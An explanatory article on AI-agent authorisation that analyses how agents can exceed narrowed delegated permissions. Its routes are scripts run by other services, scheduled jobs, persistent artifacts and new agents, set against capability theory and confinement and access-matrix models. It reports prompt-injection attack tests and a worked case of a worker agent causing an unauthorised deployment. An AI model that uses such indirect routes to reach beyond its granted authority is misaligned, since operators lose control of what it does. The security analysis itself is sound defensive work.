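# How AI agents escape narrowed permissions through scripts, scheduled jobs and new agents

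## Authority, delegation and the rule that it only narrows

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions on a computer as well as produce text. Many agents hand parts of their work to other agents, which need some permissions to do it. Under a common safety rule that security engineers call attenuation, the second agent may receive the same permissions as the first, or fewer, but never more. The rule is appealing because a person who approves the first agent's permissions also sets an upper limit for every agent further along, without having to know in advance how many there will be. But it applies only to permissions that one agent formally passes to another, and agents also affect each other and the software around them in many other ways.

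### How agents act, and why they delegate

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Without tools, the AI company Anthropic writes in *How Claude Code works*, its model Claude "can only respond with text." To turn a model into an agent, developers run it inside a host program and give it descriptions of tools, such as one that reads a file and one that runs a command. When the model outputs a request in the right format, the host program performs the operation and returns the result to the model as text. The model then outputs its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished, as Anthropic explains in *How the agent loop works*.

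One of the most useful tools for an agent is a shell, a program that accepts typed commands and starts other programs in response. An agent with a shell can start nearly anything a person at the same keyboard could, including a test suite, a compiler or another agent. A tool that writes files can also lead to a program running, because a file stays on the disk after the agent has finished, and if it contains a program, someone may run it later.

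*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request by which a model causes an outside system to read, write, compute or otherwise act on information. The paper argues that systems should decide whether to authorize each invocation when it is made, instead of trusting an agent broadly at the start. It cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share of tools that act rather than only look things up.

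Agents delegate mostly for practical reasons. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, and a long search can fill that space with material that won't be needed again. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, recommends using a subagent, a helper that searches in a separate conversation and returns only a summary. A subagent can also run on a cheaper model or follow more specialized instructions. The manual also lists limiting a subagent's tools as a benefit, and the built-in subagent for exploring a codebase cannot write or edit files. The built-in subagents inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them, and most have fewer tools, so something close to attenuation is already their default.

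*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that delegation assigns responsibility and authority as well as splitting up work, and so raises the question of who answers for the outcome. Surapani and colleagues trace an agent's authority back to people: a user who requests the task, and an operator, the organization that configures the agent, sets its policies and supplies its credentials. The user and operator sit above the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools and services that carry out the actions.

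Some of these steps are monitored more closely than others. As of July 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code needed the user's approval to run a shell command or change a file, but not to start a sub-agent. This is sensible as long as the sub-agent's own commands need the same approval.

### Two ways for a program to hold power

A permission is an operation that a program may perform directly, such as reading a particular file. Computers attach permissions to programs in two ways.

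On most machines, when a program tries to open a file, the operating system allows or refuses the attempt based on the user account the program runs under. The program presents no credential. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), call this ambient authority, authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user." They compare it to a world of doors without keys, in which each door opens when the right person walks up. File permissions in Unix, the family of operating systems behind most servers, work this way.

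Every program a person starts can do everything that person may do. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), use the card game Solitaire as their example. The game needs to draw in its window, respond to clicks and perhaps save a file. Under an ordinary account, it can also read the player's email and sell parts of it without breaking any of the system's rules.

The alternative is a capability, a token that both names a resource and permits some use of it. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define it as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves whoever presents it may access the resource. A 1966 MIT design for computers with many simultaneous users had already given each computation a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object and recorded what the computation could do with it, such as execute a stretch of memory but not read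 it as data.

Miller and Shapiro show the difference with two ways of copying a file in Unix. The standard copy program receives two file names as text and has to open the files itself. Since the user might name any file, the program needs permission to open all of them. Alternatively, the user can have the shell open the two files and connect them to a simpler program, which reads from one and writes to the other. That program needs only the two open connections. It still runs with all the user's permissions, though, because Unix has both styles and applies the account-based one to every program.

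The programs that an agent starts usually run under an account too. A host program may record that an agent should write to only one directory. But if the agent starts another program from the shell, the operating system checks the account's permissions and doesn't enforce the recorded limit unless the operator has also confined the account or the program. Surapani and colleagues report a similar pattern with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The servers that supply tools through MCP frequently run with broad access to the machines that host them.

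### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles for protecting information, two of which recur throughout current work on agents. One is least privilege, which requires every program and every user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." This limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the investigation afterwards, since fewer programs could have misused the privilege.

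Complete mediation is the requirement that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." The component that checks each action and allows or refuses it is an enforcement point. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and checks that cover startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also said designers should be skeptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Suppose an agent's permission expires at 10:15. If the system checks it at 10:10 and reuses the result at 10:20, the agent can still act on the expired permission.

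Both principles are harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) observes that least privilege assumes that needs are known, whereas an agent's needs depend on a plan it has not yet chosen. In the paper's example, an agent that has to draft a report from approved records could do the work locally or send the records to an outside analysis service. Permissions fitted exactly to the second plan would nominally satisfy least privilege but would still be excessive, because the agent could draft the report without disclosing the records.

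For complete mediation, checking that an agent may use the mail tool is not enough, because that check does not settle which mail the agent may send, or to whom. Wei and Xiong therefore require every effect, not just every tool call, to pass an enforcement point. Many systems are far from checking even every tool call. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 internet-reachable MCP servers, about two in five of which offered their tools with no authentication.

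### Attenuation as set inclusion

For the rule to be checkable, permissions have to exist as a record. A grant is a recorded set of permissions that one agent receives for one task, usually with an expiry time. Attenuation means passing on a grant that is equal to or narrower than one's own. If C stands for the set of permissions in the delegating agent's grant and C′ for the set in the new one, the core of the rule is a single condition:

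C′ ⊆ C

Every permission in the new grant must already be in the old one. Wei and Xiong add that the new grant must keep all the old one's obligations, such as a review before anything goes out, and all its restrictions on which sources of information may fill in the details of a request. It may add more of either. They also require that the new grant be valid only when the old one is.

For example, a small software team uses two agents, a planner P and a worker W, and an automated release service R. The code repository in the table is the shared store of a project's files, and scripts/ is a directory in it. Deploying means putting a new version of the software into service.

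| Program | Permissions | Where they come from | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner P | Read and write the repository | Its own grant | Before and during W's task |
| Worker W | Read the repository; write only to scripts/ | A grant from P | Expires at 10:15 |
| Release service R | Read the repository; deploy | The operator, separately | Runs a file from scripts/ at 02:00 |

Suppose the repository holds 100 files, ten of them in scripts/, and each combination of an operation and a file counts as one permission. P then has 200 permissions (100 to read and 100 to write), and W has 110 (100 to read and ten to write). All 110 are among P's 200, so the grant passes. W may also create new files in scripts/, which is allowed because P may create files anywhere in the repository. The expiry time needs its own check. W's limit of 10:15 is fine if P's grant runs until noon, but if P's grant ends at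 10:00, the system should refuse to issue W's grant as written.

The same test applies if W delegates in turn. W could let a third agent read scripts/ until 10:05. It could not let that agent write to the rest of the repository, even though P could have done so, because each new grant is compared with the grant of the agent that issues it. A delegation chain is the sequence of grants from the original issuer to the agent that finally acts. Wei and Xiong prove that no chain can end in a wider grant than it began with if enforcement points check every effect.

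The permission system compares the two sets when P passes the grant to W through a sanctioned channel, which is a route that the system monitors and checks. Afterwards, each time W tries to write a file, an enforcement point compares the attempt with the grant. It should refuse a write outside scripts/ at any time and a write inside scripts/ at 10:16. The 1966 MIT design built the first of these checks into the machine's basic instructions. One program could start another and pass it some of its own capabilities, with or without added restrictions, but the instruction for passing them could not transfer anything that the first program lacked.

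R is outside the delegation chain. P has no permission to deploy, so it could not have given that permission to R or anyone else. R's permission is legitimate because the operator granted it directly. Attenuation doesn't limit how R's permissions compare with W's, because neither delegated anything to the other.

### Permission and authority

All of these comparisons concern permissions. A program's authority is every effect it can bring about, directly or through other programs, and it can be much larger than its permissions suggest. Miller and Shapiro center their analysis on this difference. Saltzer and Schroeder had concentrated on direct access. They saw no conceptual reason to separate it from indirect access, but found that the mechanisms for controlling the two were usually quite different.

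Wei and Xiong try to close the gap by granting effects instead of permissions. In their words, "a permission names an interface; an effect names a consequence." Their scheme then depends on a reliable list of the effects each call can have, including effects on other people's systems. Such a list is fairly easy to imagine for a payment. It is harder for writing a file, since the consequences may depend on a program that opens the file hours later.

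A system can therefore approve every grant in a chain correctly while an agent's authority grows by some other route. Agents with ordinary tools have three such routes. One is to write a script that another program runs using that program's permissions. The script is an artifact, which is anything an agent leaves behind to be read or run later. The program that executes or obeys an artifact is its runner.

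Artifacts can also persist after the grant has expired. A scheduled job runs on time even if the agent that created it no longer has any permissions, and a saved setting or a note in an agent's memory can affect a session that begins days later. The remaining route is to start a new agent. If the new agent's limits come from a configuration file or a default setting, nobody has compared them with the grant of the agent that started it.

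## What the narrowing guarantee proves and what it assumes

To enforce attenuation, the server that stores the repository must check that W's grant is genuine and no wider than P's, often without contacting whoever issued P's grant. Cryptographic credentials make this check quick, and a short proof shows that if every grant in a chain passes it, none is wider than the first. But the proof relies on assumptions about which actions the system checks and which grant it checks them against, and an ordinary nightly release can break those assumptions.

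### Macaroons

Current proposals for agents build on the macaroon, a credential for cloud services that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in *Macaroons* (2014). The holder of a macaroon can narrow it by adding a caveat, a condition that every request made with the macaroon must meet. Macaroons rely on a keyed digest (HMAC), a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Nobody can produce the right string without the key or recover the key from the string.

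Suppose the repository server has a secret key K. To issue a macaroon to P, the server picks a random number n and computes a digest s₀ from K and n. P then narrows the macaroon for W by using each digest as the key for the next one:

s₀ = HMAC(K, n)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "write only to scripts/")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "time before 10:15")

P gives W the number n, the two caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. W can narrow the macaroon further by adding a third caveat, which requires only the key s₂. W would need s₁ to remove the 10:15 limit, and it cannot compute s₁ from s₂. When W makes a request, the server recomputes the whole chain from K, compares the result with s₂, and tests each caveat against the request. W would gain nothing by adding a looser caveat, such as "time before noon", because all the caveats have to hold.

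With this design, nobody needs to compare W's permissions with P's. An extra condition can never allow a request that would otherwise fail, so any macaroon that W derives is equal to or narrower than P's.

Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that it is a clear disadvantage that only the service with the secret key can check a macaroon. A macaroon is also a bearer credential, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it unless a caveat prevents this.

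### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) adapts the idea to AI agents and replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a token, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Each token lists the tools an agent may call and the limits on their arguments, such as the paths where it may write files. It also contains its holder's public key. A root issuer signs the first token in a chain, and each holder can then create a narrower token for another agent and sign it without contacting the issuer. By contrast, the token-exchange procedure in OAuth, the main web standard for delegated access, requires a call to a central server for each new token.

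The draft sets six invariants, which are conditions that every chain must satisfy:

| Invariant | Condition | In W's case |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation authority | The holder of the parent token signed the new one | P signed W's token |
| Depth | The new token is exactly one step further along, within the parent's limit on chain length | W is one step below P |
| Lifetime | The new token expires no later than its parent | W's token expires at 10:15, and P's at noon |
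| Capability | The new token allows nothing that its parent does not | W can write only to scripts/ |
| Linkage | The new token contains a digital fingerprint of its exact parent | W's token belongs to P's token for this task |
| Possession | Whoever uses the token signs each request with the key it names | W signs its request to write a file |

The capability invariant is the hardest to check. There may be infinitely many possible arguments, so the checker can't list them all. Niyikiza instead defines comparison rules for each type of limit. For example, a single fixed value may replace a list that contains it, and one list may replace another if it adds no new values. The checker must reject any combination the rules don't cover.

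The draft's core types of limit do not include "any path inside this directory", so W's grant would need an extension. Niyikiza gives such a limit as an example of one. An enforcement point that does not recognize the limit must refuse the request, because ignoring it would remove a restriction.

To write a file, W sends the server P's token, its own token, and a freshly signed statement of the tool and arguments it wants to use. The server then does the following:

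1. It checks the signature on P's token using the issuer's public key.
2. It checks W's token against P's, including the signature, fingerprint, depth, expiry time and capabilities. In a longer chain, it repeats this for every neighboring pair.
3. It checks that the last token allows this tool with these arguments.
4. It checks W's signature on the request and that the request is recent.

If any step fails, the server refuses the request. These checks need no network connection and can be fast. Wei and Xiong cite tests of a similar system, cA2A, in which verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per delegation.

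A drawback of working offline is that the draft provides no way to revoke an individual token before it expires. On the OAuth mailing list, Neil Madden raised the further concern that W holds a copy of P's broader token, which remains valid, because W has to present the whole chain. With a macaroon, W would never receive the digest it needed to recover P's permissions. Niyikiza replied that W cannot use P's token without P's private key. The token deliberately remains valid because P may need to keep working and delegate to several agents. However, anyone who steals P's key can use all the permissions in P's token until it expires.

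Niyikiza's proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards. It is not an adopted standard, and this version expires on 17 December 2026. Niyikiza works for Tenuo, which supplies the reference implementation and so has an interest in the format's success. As of June 2026, formal verification of the comparison rules was still in progress, but a search through small cases, with up to eight limits and eight values, had found no violations.

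*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), written on behalf of another company, Attenu, proposes a similar check and adds optional lists of revoked tokens. Asor requires the authority an agent exercises at any step to be a subset of what the previous agent granted. But Asor defines authority as the operations and limits recorded in a token, which leaves out anything the agent can bring about through other programs.

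### The proof that delegation cannot amplify

Wei and Xiong's attenuation rule covers a grant's allowed effects (C), obligations (O), restrictions on sources of information (X) and conditions of validity (Δ). A new grant γ′ is equal to or narrower than an existing grant γ, written γ′ ≤ γ, when all of the following hold:

C′ ⊆ C,  O ⊆ O′,  X ⊆ X′,  Δ′ ⇒ Δ

Here ⇒ means "implies".

The theorem "delegation cannot amplify" covers chains of delegation that start from a root grant, γ₀. It assumes that every delegation produces an equal or narrower grant, and that an enforcement point verifies the credential and applies the model's authorization test. From these assumptions, it proves that every grant in the chain satisfies γ ≤ γ₀, and that no sequence of actions can produce an effect outside the root grant's set, C₀.

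The claim about grants is proved by induction on the length of the chain. The root grant equals itself, so γ₀ ≤ γ₀. If the grant after n delegations satisfies γₙ ≤ γ₀, and the next agent receives a grant γₙ₊₁ ≤ γₙ, then γₙ₊₁ ≤ γ₀, because a subset of a subset is a subset and the other conditions carry over in the same way. For the claim about effects, Wei and Xiong note that an enforcement point compares every call with the grant presented. That grant lies within γ₀, so every effect the enforcement point permits does too.

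This is a standard result. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) gives a one-line version for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that can call one another. It concludes that authority can never increase along a delegation chain.

Wei and Xiong state two assumptions behind their theorem. The first is authority integrity, which means that grants and credentials must arrive through a signed channel and ordinary data can never serve as a grant. The second is complete mediation, which they define as testing every effect against "the governing grant".

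Wei and Xiong also prove a stronger result about the effects that actually occur, rather than those the system permits. This result requires each call to have a true effect contract, their name for the certified list of the call's possible effects. The list may include effects that never happen, but it must not omit any that do. They say they cannot guarantee this for outside services whose workings are hidden.

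### Limiting the damage along a chain

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, combines narrowing with a limit on damage. In this system, software outside the model tracks each session, which begins with a person's request, and narrows the permissions at every delegation. It also keeps a damage budget. The operator gives each resource a score between 0 and 1 for how much harm its misuse could do. An agent's blast radius consists of the resources within its scope that it can still afford:

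BR(pᵢ) = {r in the scope of pᵢ : damage(r) ≤ budget(pᵢ) − spent(pᵢ)}

Here pᵢ is the agent after i delegations. An agent that has spent 0.2 of a budget of 0.6 cannot use any resource with a score above 0.4. If it delegates, the new agent's scope and budget can be no larger than its own, and the 0.2 still counts as spent. The new agent's blast radius is therefore a subset of the first agent's, and the same holds for every later delegation. Muruaga calls this Blast Radius Monotonicity.

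The system also prohibits some combinations of actions within a session. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential documents and to email outsiders, but not to do both in the same session.

Muruaga tested the system on 3,154 instances, including some from three public benchmarks. In the most informative test, Muruaga let the agent make one legitimate tool call and then inserted the attacker's call directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. The result therefore did not depend on whether the model resisted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The test covered 609 pairs of a task and an attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging work.

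| Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out data or money | 75–100%, depending on the category | 0% |
| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. But 60.4% of the 510 attacks meant to cause harm directly succeeded, mostly because a single permitted action was enough. The protection against theft depended on a complete list of prohibited combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts to steal data succeeded.

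The restrictions also made agents less useful. Across 949 AgentDojo combinations, the share of legitimate tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed fell by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement and by 8.6 points when Muruaga simulated a person approving high-impact actions. Completion fell most on banking tasks, from 68.8% to 50.0% under strict enforcement.

Most of these results concern prohibited combinations and checks on whether an action fits the task. The test of narrowing itself was much smaller, using 99 scenarios that Muruaga constructed with chains of two to eight delegations. All 99 had the expected outcome, which suggests the implementation works but doesn't show how often real attacks bypass the chain.

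Muruaga assumes that an adversary cannot operate across sessions. When a session ends, the system discards its record of which actions an agent has combined, so an agent can read a document in one session and send it in another. This attack was one of Muruaga's adaptive tests, and it succeeded, as expected from the design. The system did catch a similar attack within a single session, in which an agent copied data to an intermediate file before sending it.

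The team's release service depends on such a gap between sessions. W finishes its work in the morning, and R runs a file from scripts/ at 02:00. Even if the system kept a record of W's earlier actions, it would still have to connect them to R, which shares no delegation chain with W. The definition of blast radius has the same limitation, because it counts only resources in an agent's own scope. Muruaga concludes that a compromised sub-agent's scope and budget limit the damage it can do, but this follows only if the sub-agent cannot get another program to do the damage.

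### A deployment outside every grant in the chain

Suppose W writes a file to scripts/ at 10:05, and running the file starts a deployment. W may have misunderstood its task, or an attacker may have misled it. The server checks W's token, finds that it allows writing to scripts/, and accepts the file.

At 02:00, R reads the file, runs it, and deploys a new version of the software. The operator gave R permission to read the repository and to deploy, so these operations pass their checks too. W's grant expired long ago, but this doesn't matter because R does not use it.

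W has now caused a deployment, although its 110 permissions do not include deploying. Neither do P's 200. The grants and the effects form different graphs:

```
GRANTS
  issuer   ───> P ───> W
  operator ───> R

EFFECTS
  P instructs W ───> W writes a file ───> R runs the file ───> deployment
```

The graph of effects has an unbroken path from P to the deployment, even though the graph of grants has no path from P or W to R. Attenuation limits each step from one grant to the next, but the step from W's file to R's action involves no new grant, so the permission system has nothing to compare.

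The claim that grants never widen still holds, since W's grant is within P's. The claim about effects does not apply to the deployment, because its proof assumes that the enforcement point uses a grant that descends from γ₀. If γ₀ is P's grant, R's grant does not descend from it. An enforcement point did check the deployment, but it used R's grant. If the goal is to keep everything that P's chain causes within P's grant, the assumption that failed is therefore complete mediation against the governing grant.

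One could instead choose a larger root grant that covers everything the operator can authorize, and treat P, W and R as branches below it. The theorem would then apply to all three programs. But this root grant would have to include deployment, or R could not have received permission to deploy. The theorem would show that the deployment was within the operator's limits, but it would not prevent W from causing it.

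Wei and Xiong's separate theorem that data cannot widen authority doesn't rule this out either. Under the theorem, data may influence which permitted effects occur but cannot add to them. W's file is data to R, and R is already permitted to deploy, so the file can lead R to deploy without violating the theorem.

In one sense, authority did narrow from P to W, because W gained no power that P lacked. P can also write to scripts/, so it could have caused the same deployment without W. But P already had more authority than its grant showed, and it passed some of this hidden authority to W through attenuation. A person who approved P's 200 permissions as an upper limit on the whole chain would have been wrong before P delegated anything.

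### What the token draft covers

Niyikiza lists seven threats that the tokens mitigate and five that they do not. The deployment falls partly under both lists.

One of the unmitigated threats is misuse of tools within a token's limits. The tokens do not control which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order, or how many times, so Niyikiza also recommends rate limits, audit logs and monitoring. This threat includes W's decision to write the file, but its description omits the possibility that a permitted call could lead to an effect outside the token's limits, so a reader could reasonably expect any damage from W to stay inside scripts/.

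The list of mitigated threats encourages that expectation. Niyikiza writes that a token's scope limits the damage a compromised sub-agent can do, and that an attacker cannot use the sub-agent to reach broader authority. This is true of the tool calls W makes with its token, but not if authority includes what W can cause R to do.

Niyikiza also lists protection against the confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The protection works when a program acts only under a token that somebody presents for the current request. R has a standing permission from the operator, and nobody presents a token at 02:00. If R required one before each deployment, W could not supply it. Asor argues that prompt injection cannot make an agent exercise authority that its parent lacked, but this too holds only for the operations in the agent's token.

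The tokens could still help an investigator. W signed its request to write the file, so the server could keep proof of who wrote it. But the draft does not attach this proof to the file or require R to look for it.

### Defending the theorem

Defenders of attenuation could reply that the example does not refute the theorem. Either the deployment bypassed mediation, so one of the theorem's assumptions was false, or the operator mistakenly gave R too many permissions.

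The first part of this reply is logically correct, since a theorem need not hold when its assumptions fail. But the reply makes complete mediation much more demanding than it first appears. The server checked every operation in the example. To compare the deployment with W's grant as well, it would need to know that W wrote the file R was running, and which grant W used to write it. The system would therefore have to trace causes through stored files in addition to checking every operation, and the tokens provide no way to do this.

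It is harder to argue that R had too many permissions, because a release service has to read the software and deploy it, and R can do nothing else. The operator could prevent the deployment by stopping R from running files that W can change, and this would often be sensible. But each grant may be as small as its task allows, and the danger comes from combining W's write access with R's nightly schedule. The attenuation check would miss this because it never compares W's grant with R's. The operator could even add R after P had delegated to W, which would make W's existing grant more powerful without changing it.

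Effect contracts allow a better defense. Since a contract must include effects on other systems, a true contract for writing to scripts/ would have to list deployment. The enforcement point would then refuse writes from both W and P, because neither has permission to deploy. The team would have to keep both agents out of scripts/ or give both permission to deploy, which would undermine the point of restricting them.

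A more precise contract could depend on the contents of the file, so that W could write harmless scripts. But no general method predicts everything a program will do, and a contract must not leave anything out. For many files, a safe contract would therefore have to include everything R can do. The operator would also have to update the contract whenever a new service started running files from the directory.

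*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) proposes changing what a grant records by distinguishing the authority to perform an action from the authority to cause it. A bank customer, for example, cannot operate the bank's internal systems but may be entitled to cause a payment through them. Similarly, P's grant could record whether P may cause a deployment, even though only R can perform one. If P had this authority and passed it to W, R's deployment would be legitimate. Otherwise, W's file must not be able to trigger a deployment by R, so a rule for running files would need to take account of who wrote them.

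*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) likewise separates the program that performs an action from the request that caused it. It proves that a confused deputy cannot arise if certain conditions hold. One condition is that the programs performing actions have no authority of their own outside the chains that the system tracks. R does not meet this condition because the operator gave it permanent permission to deploy.

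## The confused deputy and the theory of indirect authority

The operator gave R permission to deploy, but W's file determined how R used it. Engineers encountered the same kind of problem in the 1970s, when a program on a shared computer destroyed a company's billing records using a permission it was supposed to have. In the same decade, researchers worked out when one program can act through another. Their results apply to W and R with little change and let us state exactly what attenuation limits.

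### How a compiler overwrote the billing records

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident involving a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler translates source code into a form a computer can run.

1. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output.
2. Tymshare's engineers changed the compiler to record which language features people used. It wrote these statistics to a file in the system directory that also held the compiler.
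3. To make this possible, the engineers gave the compiler a license to write to files in that directory.
4. The directory also held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system checked the license and allowed the request, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

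Checking the compiler's permissions could not have prevented this, because the compiler had permission. The operating system could not distinguish a write that served Tymshare from one that served a user. Checking the user's permissions instead would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics, since the statistics file needed protection from users too.

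Hardy considers whether the compiler should have checked the file name. It could not refuse every name in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It also could not refuse every name in the system directory, since some users might have legitimate access to files there. A list of forbidden names would have needed an update whenever someone added a sensitive file. The compiler's code had been correct until the engineers added the license.

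Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each." It had no way to state which master's authority it meant to use for a particular write. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to coding agents. The agent's two masters are the person who installed it and whatever outside document or tool description it last retrieved.

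### What capabilities fix, and what they leave open

Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own license and the user's permissions. This worked for the billing file, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and things other than files also needed protection.

Hardy's preferred remedy is capabilities, tokens that both name a resource and permit its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the destination instead of a name. Someone with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for it, and the compiler would never need to work out whose permission applied.

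This remedy doesn't help with R, because R opens the file it is supposed to open. W may write the file and R may read it, so a capability for the file would be legitimate too. The problem arises when R runs the file's contents, which then determine how R uses its permission to deploy.

Hardy mentions this as a companion problem, the Trojan horse, in which a person who runs a program gives it their own authority. R is in the position of that person, and W supplied the program. A capability system could run W's file with only the capabilities that W provides, much as the operating system KeyKOS could confine a newly created program, so the file could not deploy anything. But R's job is to run files that deploy software, so it has to lend its permission to some of them. A capability to deploy works equally well for good and bad files, so someone must choose between them on other grounds, such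 as who wrote them.

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) gives the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks for programs in a simple language, and proves that capabilities cannot prevent all such attacks. It also relates the problem to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence what should be protected from it.

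### Lampson's confinement problem

Concern about indirect effects is older than Hardy's article. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs a service that someone else wrote and wants to stop it from passing confidential data to its owner. Even if the system blocks every unauthorized file access, the service could write the data to a file in its owner's directory for the owner to collect later, encode the data in its bill, or vary its use of the processor in a pattern that another program could detect.

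Lampson groups these leaks into three kinds of channel. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, have another purpose. Covert channels, such as the load on the processor, were never meant to carry information. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. The scripts/ directory is a storage channel because W writes to it in the morning and R reads from it at 02:00.

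Lampson also proposes a rule of transitivity, under which any untrusted program that a confined program calls must be confined too. A call here means any transfer of control that the confined program causes. It is debatable whether W calls R in this sense, because the clock starts R and W's file only determines what R does next.

Under Lampson's standard, a trusted program must not leak the customer's data or help a confined program leak them. If the rule covered deployments as well as secrets, R would fail it, because R would make an improper deployment when W called it, though never on its own. The operator could not then defend a call from W to R by saying that R is trusted.

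Lampson thought that storage channels were fairly easy to block and that the hard part was finding them all. One of his examples uses only locks, which prevent two programs from opening a file for reading and writing at the same time. A program can send a message through the locks by opening and closing files, without writing anything. A team that uses agents similarly has to find every file, setting and message that a more powerful program might act on.

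### Whether a right can leak

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether anyone can predict where rights will end up. They represented a system as a table called an access matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might act on. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that thing, such as read or write. A fixed set of commands can change the table. For example, one command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

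A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. The starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. Their proof makes an access matrix imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with a tape of symbols. Each cell of the tape becomes a row in the matrix, ownership links each cell to the next, and rights record the symbols and the machine's current state. Commands carry out the machine's moves. A certain right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can decide in general whether that will happen.

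An algorithm can decide safety for some restricted systems, such as those in which every command makes only one basic change. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the original proof of how hard it is to decide safety in this case. Such systems are too restricted for most purposes, since creating a file and recording its owner already takes two changes. Safety is also decidable if a system has no commands for creating new users, programs or files, but deciding it probably takes an impractical amount of time.

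The result shows only that a designer can choose rules that make safety undecidable. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, complains that people often misread it to mean that safety is never decidable. Harrison and colleagues had warned against the same mistake and encouraged researchers to look for useful systems in which safety is decidable.

W and R pose a bigger problem for the safety test than undecidability, because the table can pass the test while R still deploys the software at 02:00. Suppose only the operator can grant the right to deploy. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing reliable parties from the table before testing it, since otherwise the test flags every right they could choose to give away. With the operator removed, no command can put the right to deploy in W's row, so the table is safe for that right.

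The advice to remove reliable parties could even hide the problem. R will never pass its right to anyone, so an analyst might count it as reliable and remove it too. The model would then omit the route from W's file to the deployment.

Harrison and colleagues show how to represent some indirect access. In one example, a program reads a file through a second program, and a command briefly adds the read right to the first program's row. A similar command could give W the right to deploy while R runs W's file, and the test would then report a leak. But whoever wrote that command would already have to know that R runs files W can change.

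### Take-grant and transfers through intermediaries

Safety is easy to decide in the take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder introduced in 1976. The model represents rights as a graph whose nodes are either subjects, which are active, like users and running programs, or objects, which are passive, like files. An arrow from one node to another carries one or more of four rights: read, write, take and grant.

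Subjects can change the graph in four ways. A subject with the take right over another node can copy any right that node holds. A subject with the grant right over a node can give it any of the subject's own rights. A subject can also create a new node with any rights over it, or remove rights it holds. Bishop (1988) explains in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* that the time needed to decide whether someone can acquire a right grows only in proportion to the size of the starting graph, even though the supply of new nodes is unlimited.

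In *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, Bishop and Snyder (1979) noticed that this test misses information that moves without any transfer of rights. In their example, Baker cannot read Charlie's file, but both can use the same mailbox. If Charlie copies the file into the mailbox, Baker can read the copy. They call gaining a right de jure, and gaining the information without the right de facto.

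They give four rules for de facto transfers. In each one, information from z can reach x by way of y:

| Rule | Rights needed | Who has to act | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | x can read y; z can write to y | x and z | z leaves information in y, and x reads it |
| Pass | y can read z and write to x | y | y copies information from z to x |
| Spy | x can read y; y can read z | x and y | y reads z, and x watches |
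| Find | z can write to y; y can write to x | y and z | z gives information to y, which passes it to x |

Each rule adds a dashed arrow to the graph to show that x can in effect read z. The arrow is not a right, and x cannot pass it on with take or grant. But the other de facto rules can build on it, so applying a few rules in sequence can reveal a long route.

If nobody transfers any rights, information can travel along a path exactly when each link carries it in the correct direction and some subject at that link can move it. Two objects in a row block the path, because neither can act. An ordinary graph search can check for such a path quickly. Bishop and Snyder also give a fast test for cases that combine transfers of rights and information.

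### W and R as a graph

To apply the model to the team, let F be the file in scripts/ and D the software in service, and treat deployment as writing to D. W and R are subjects, and F and D are objects:

```
W ──write──> F <──read── R ──write──> D
```

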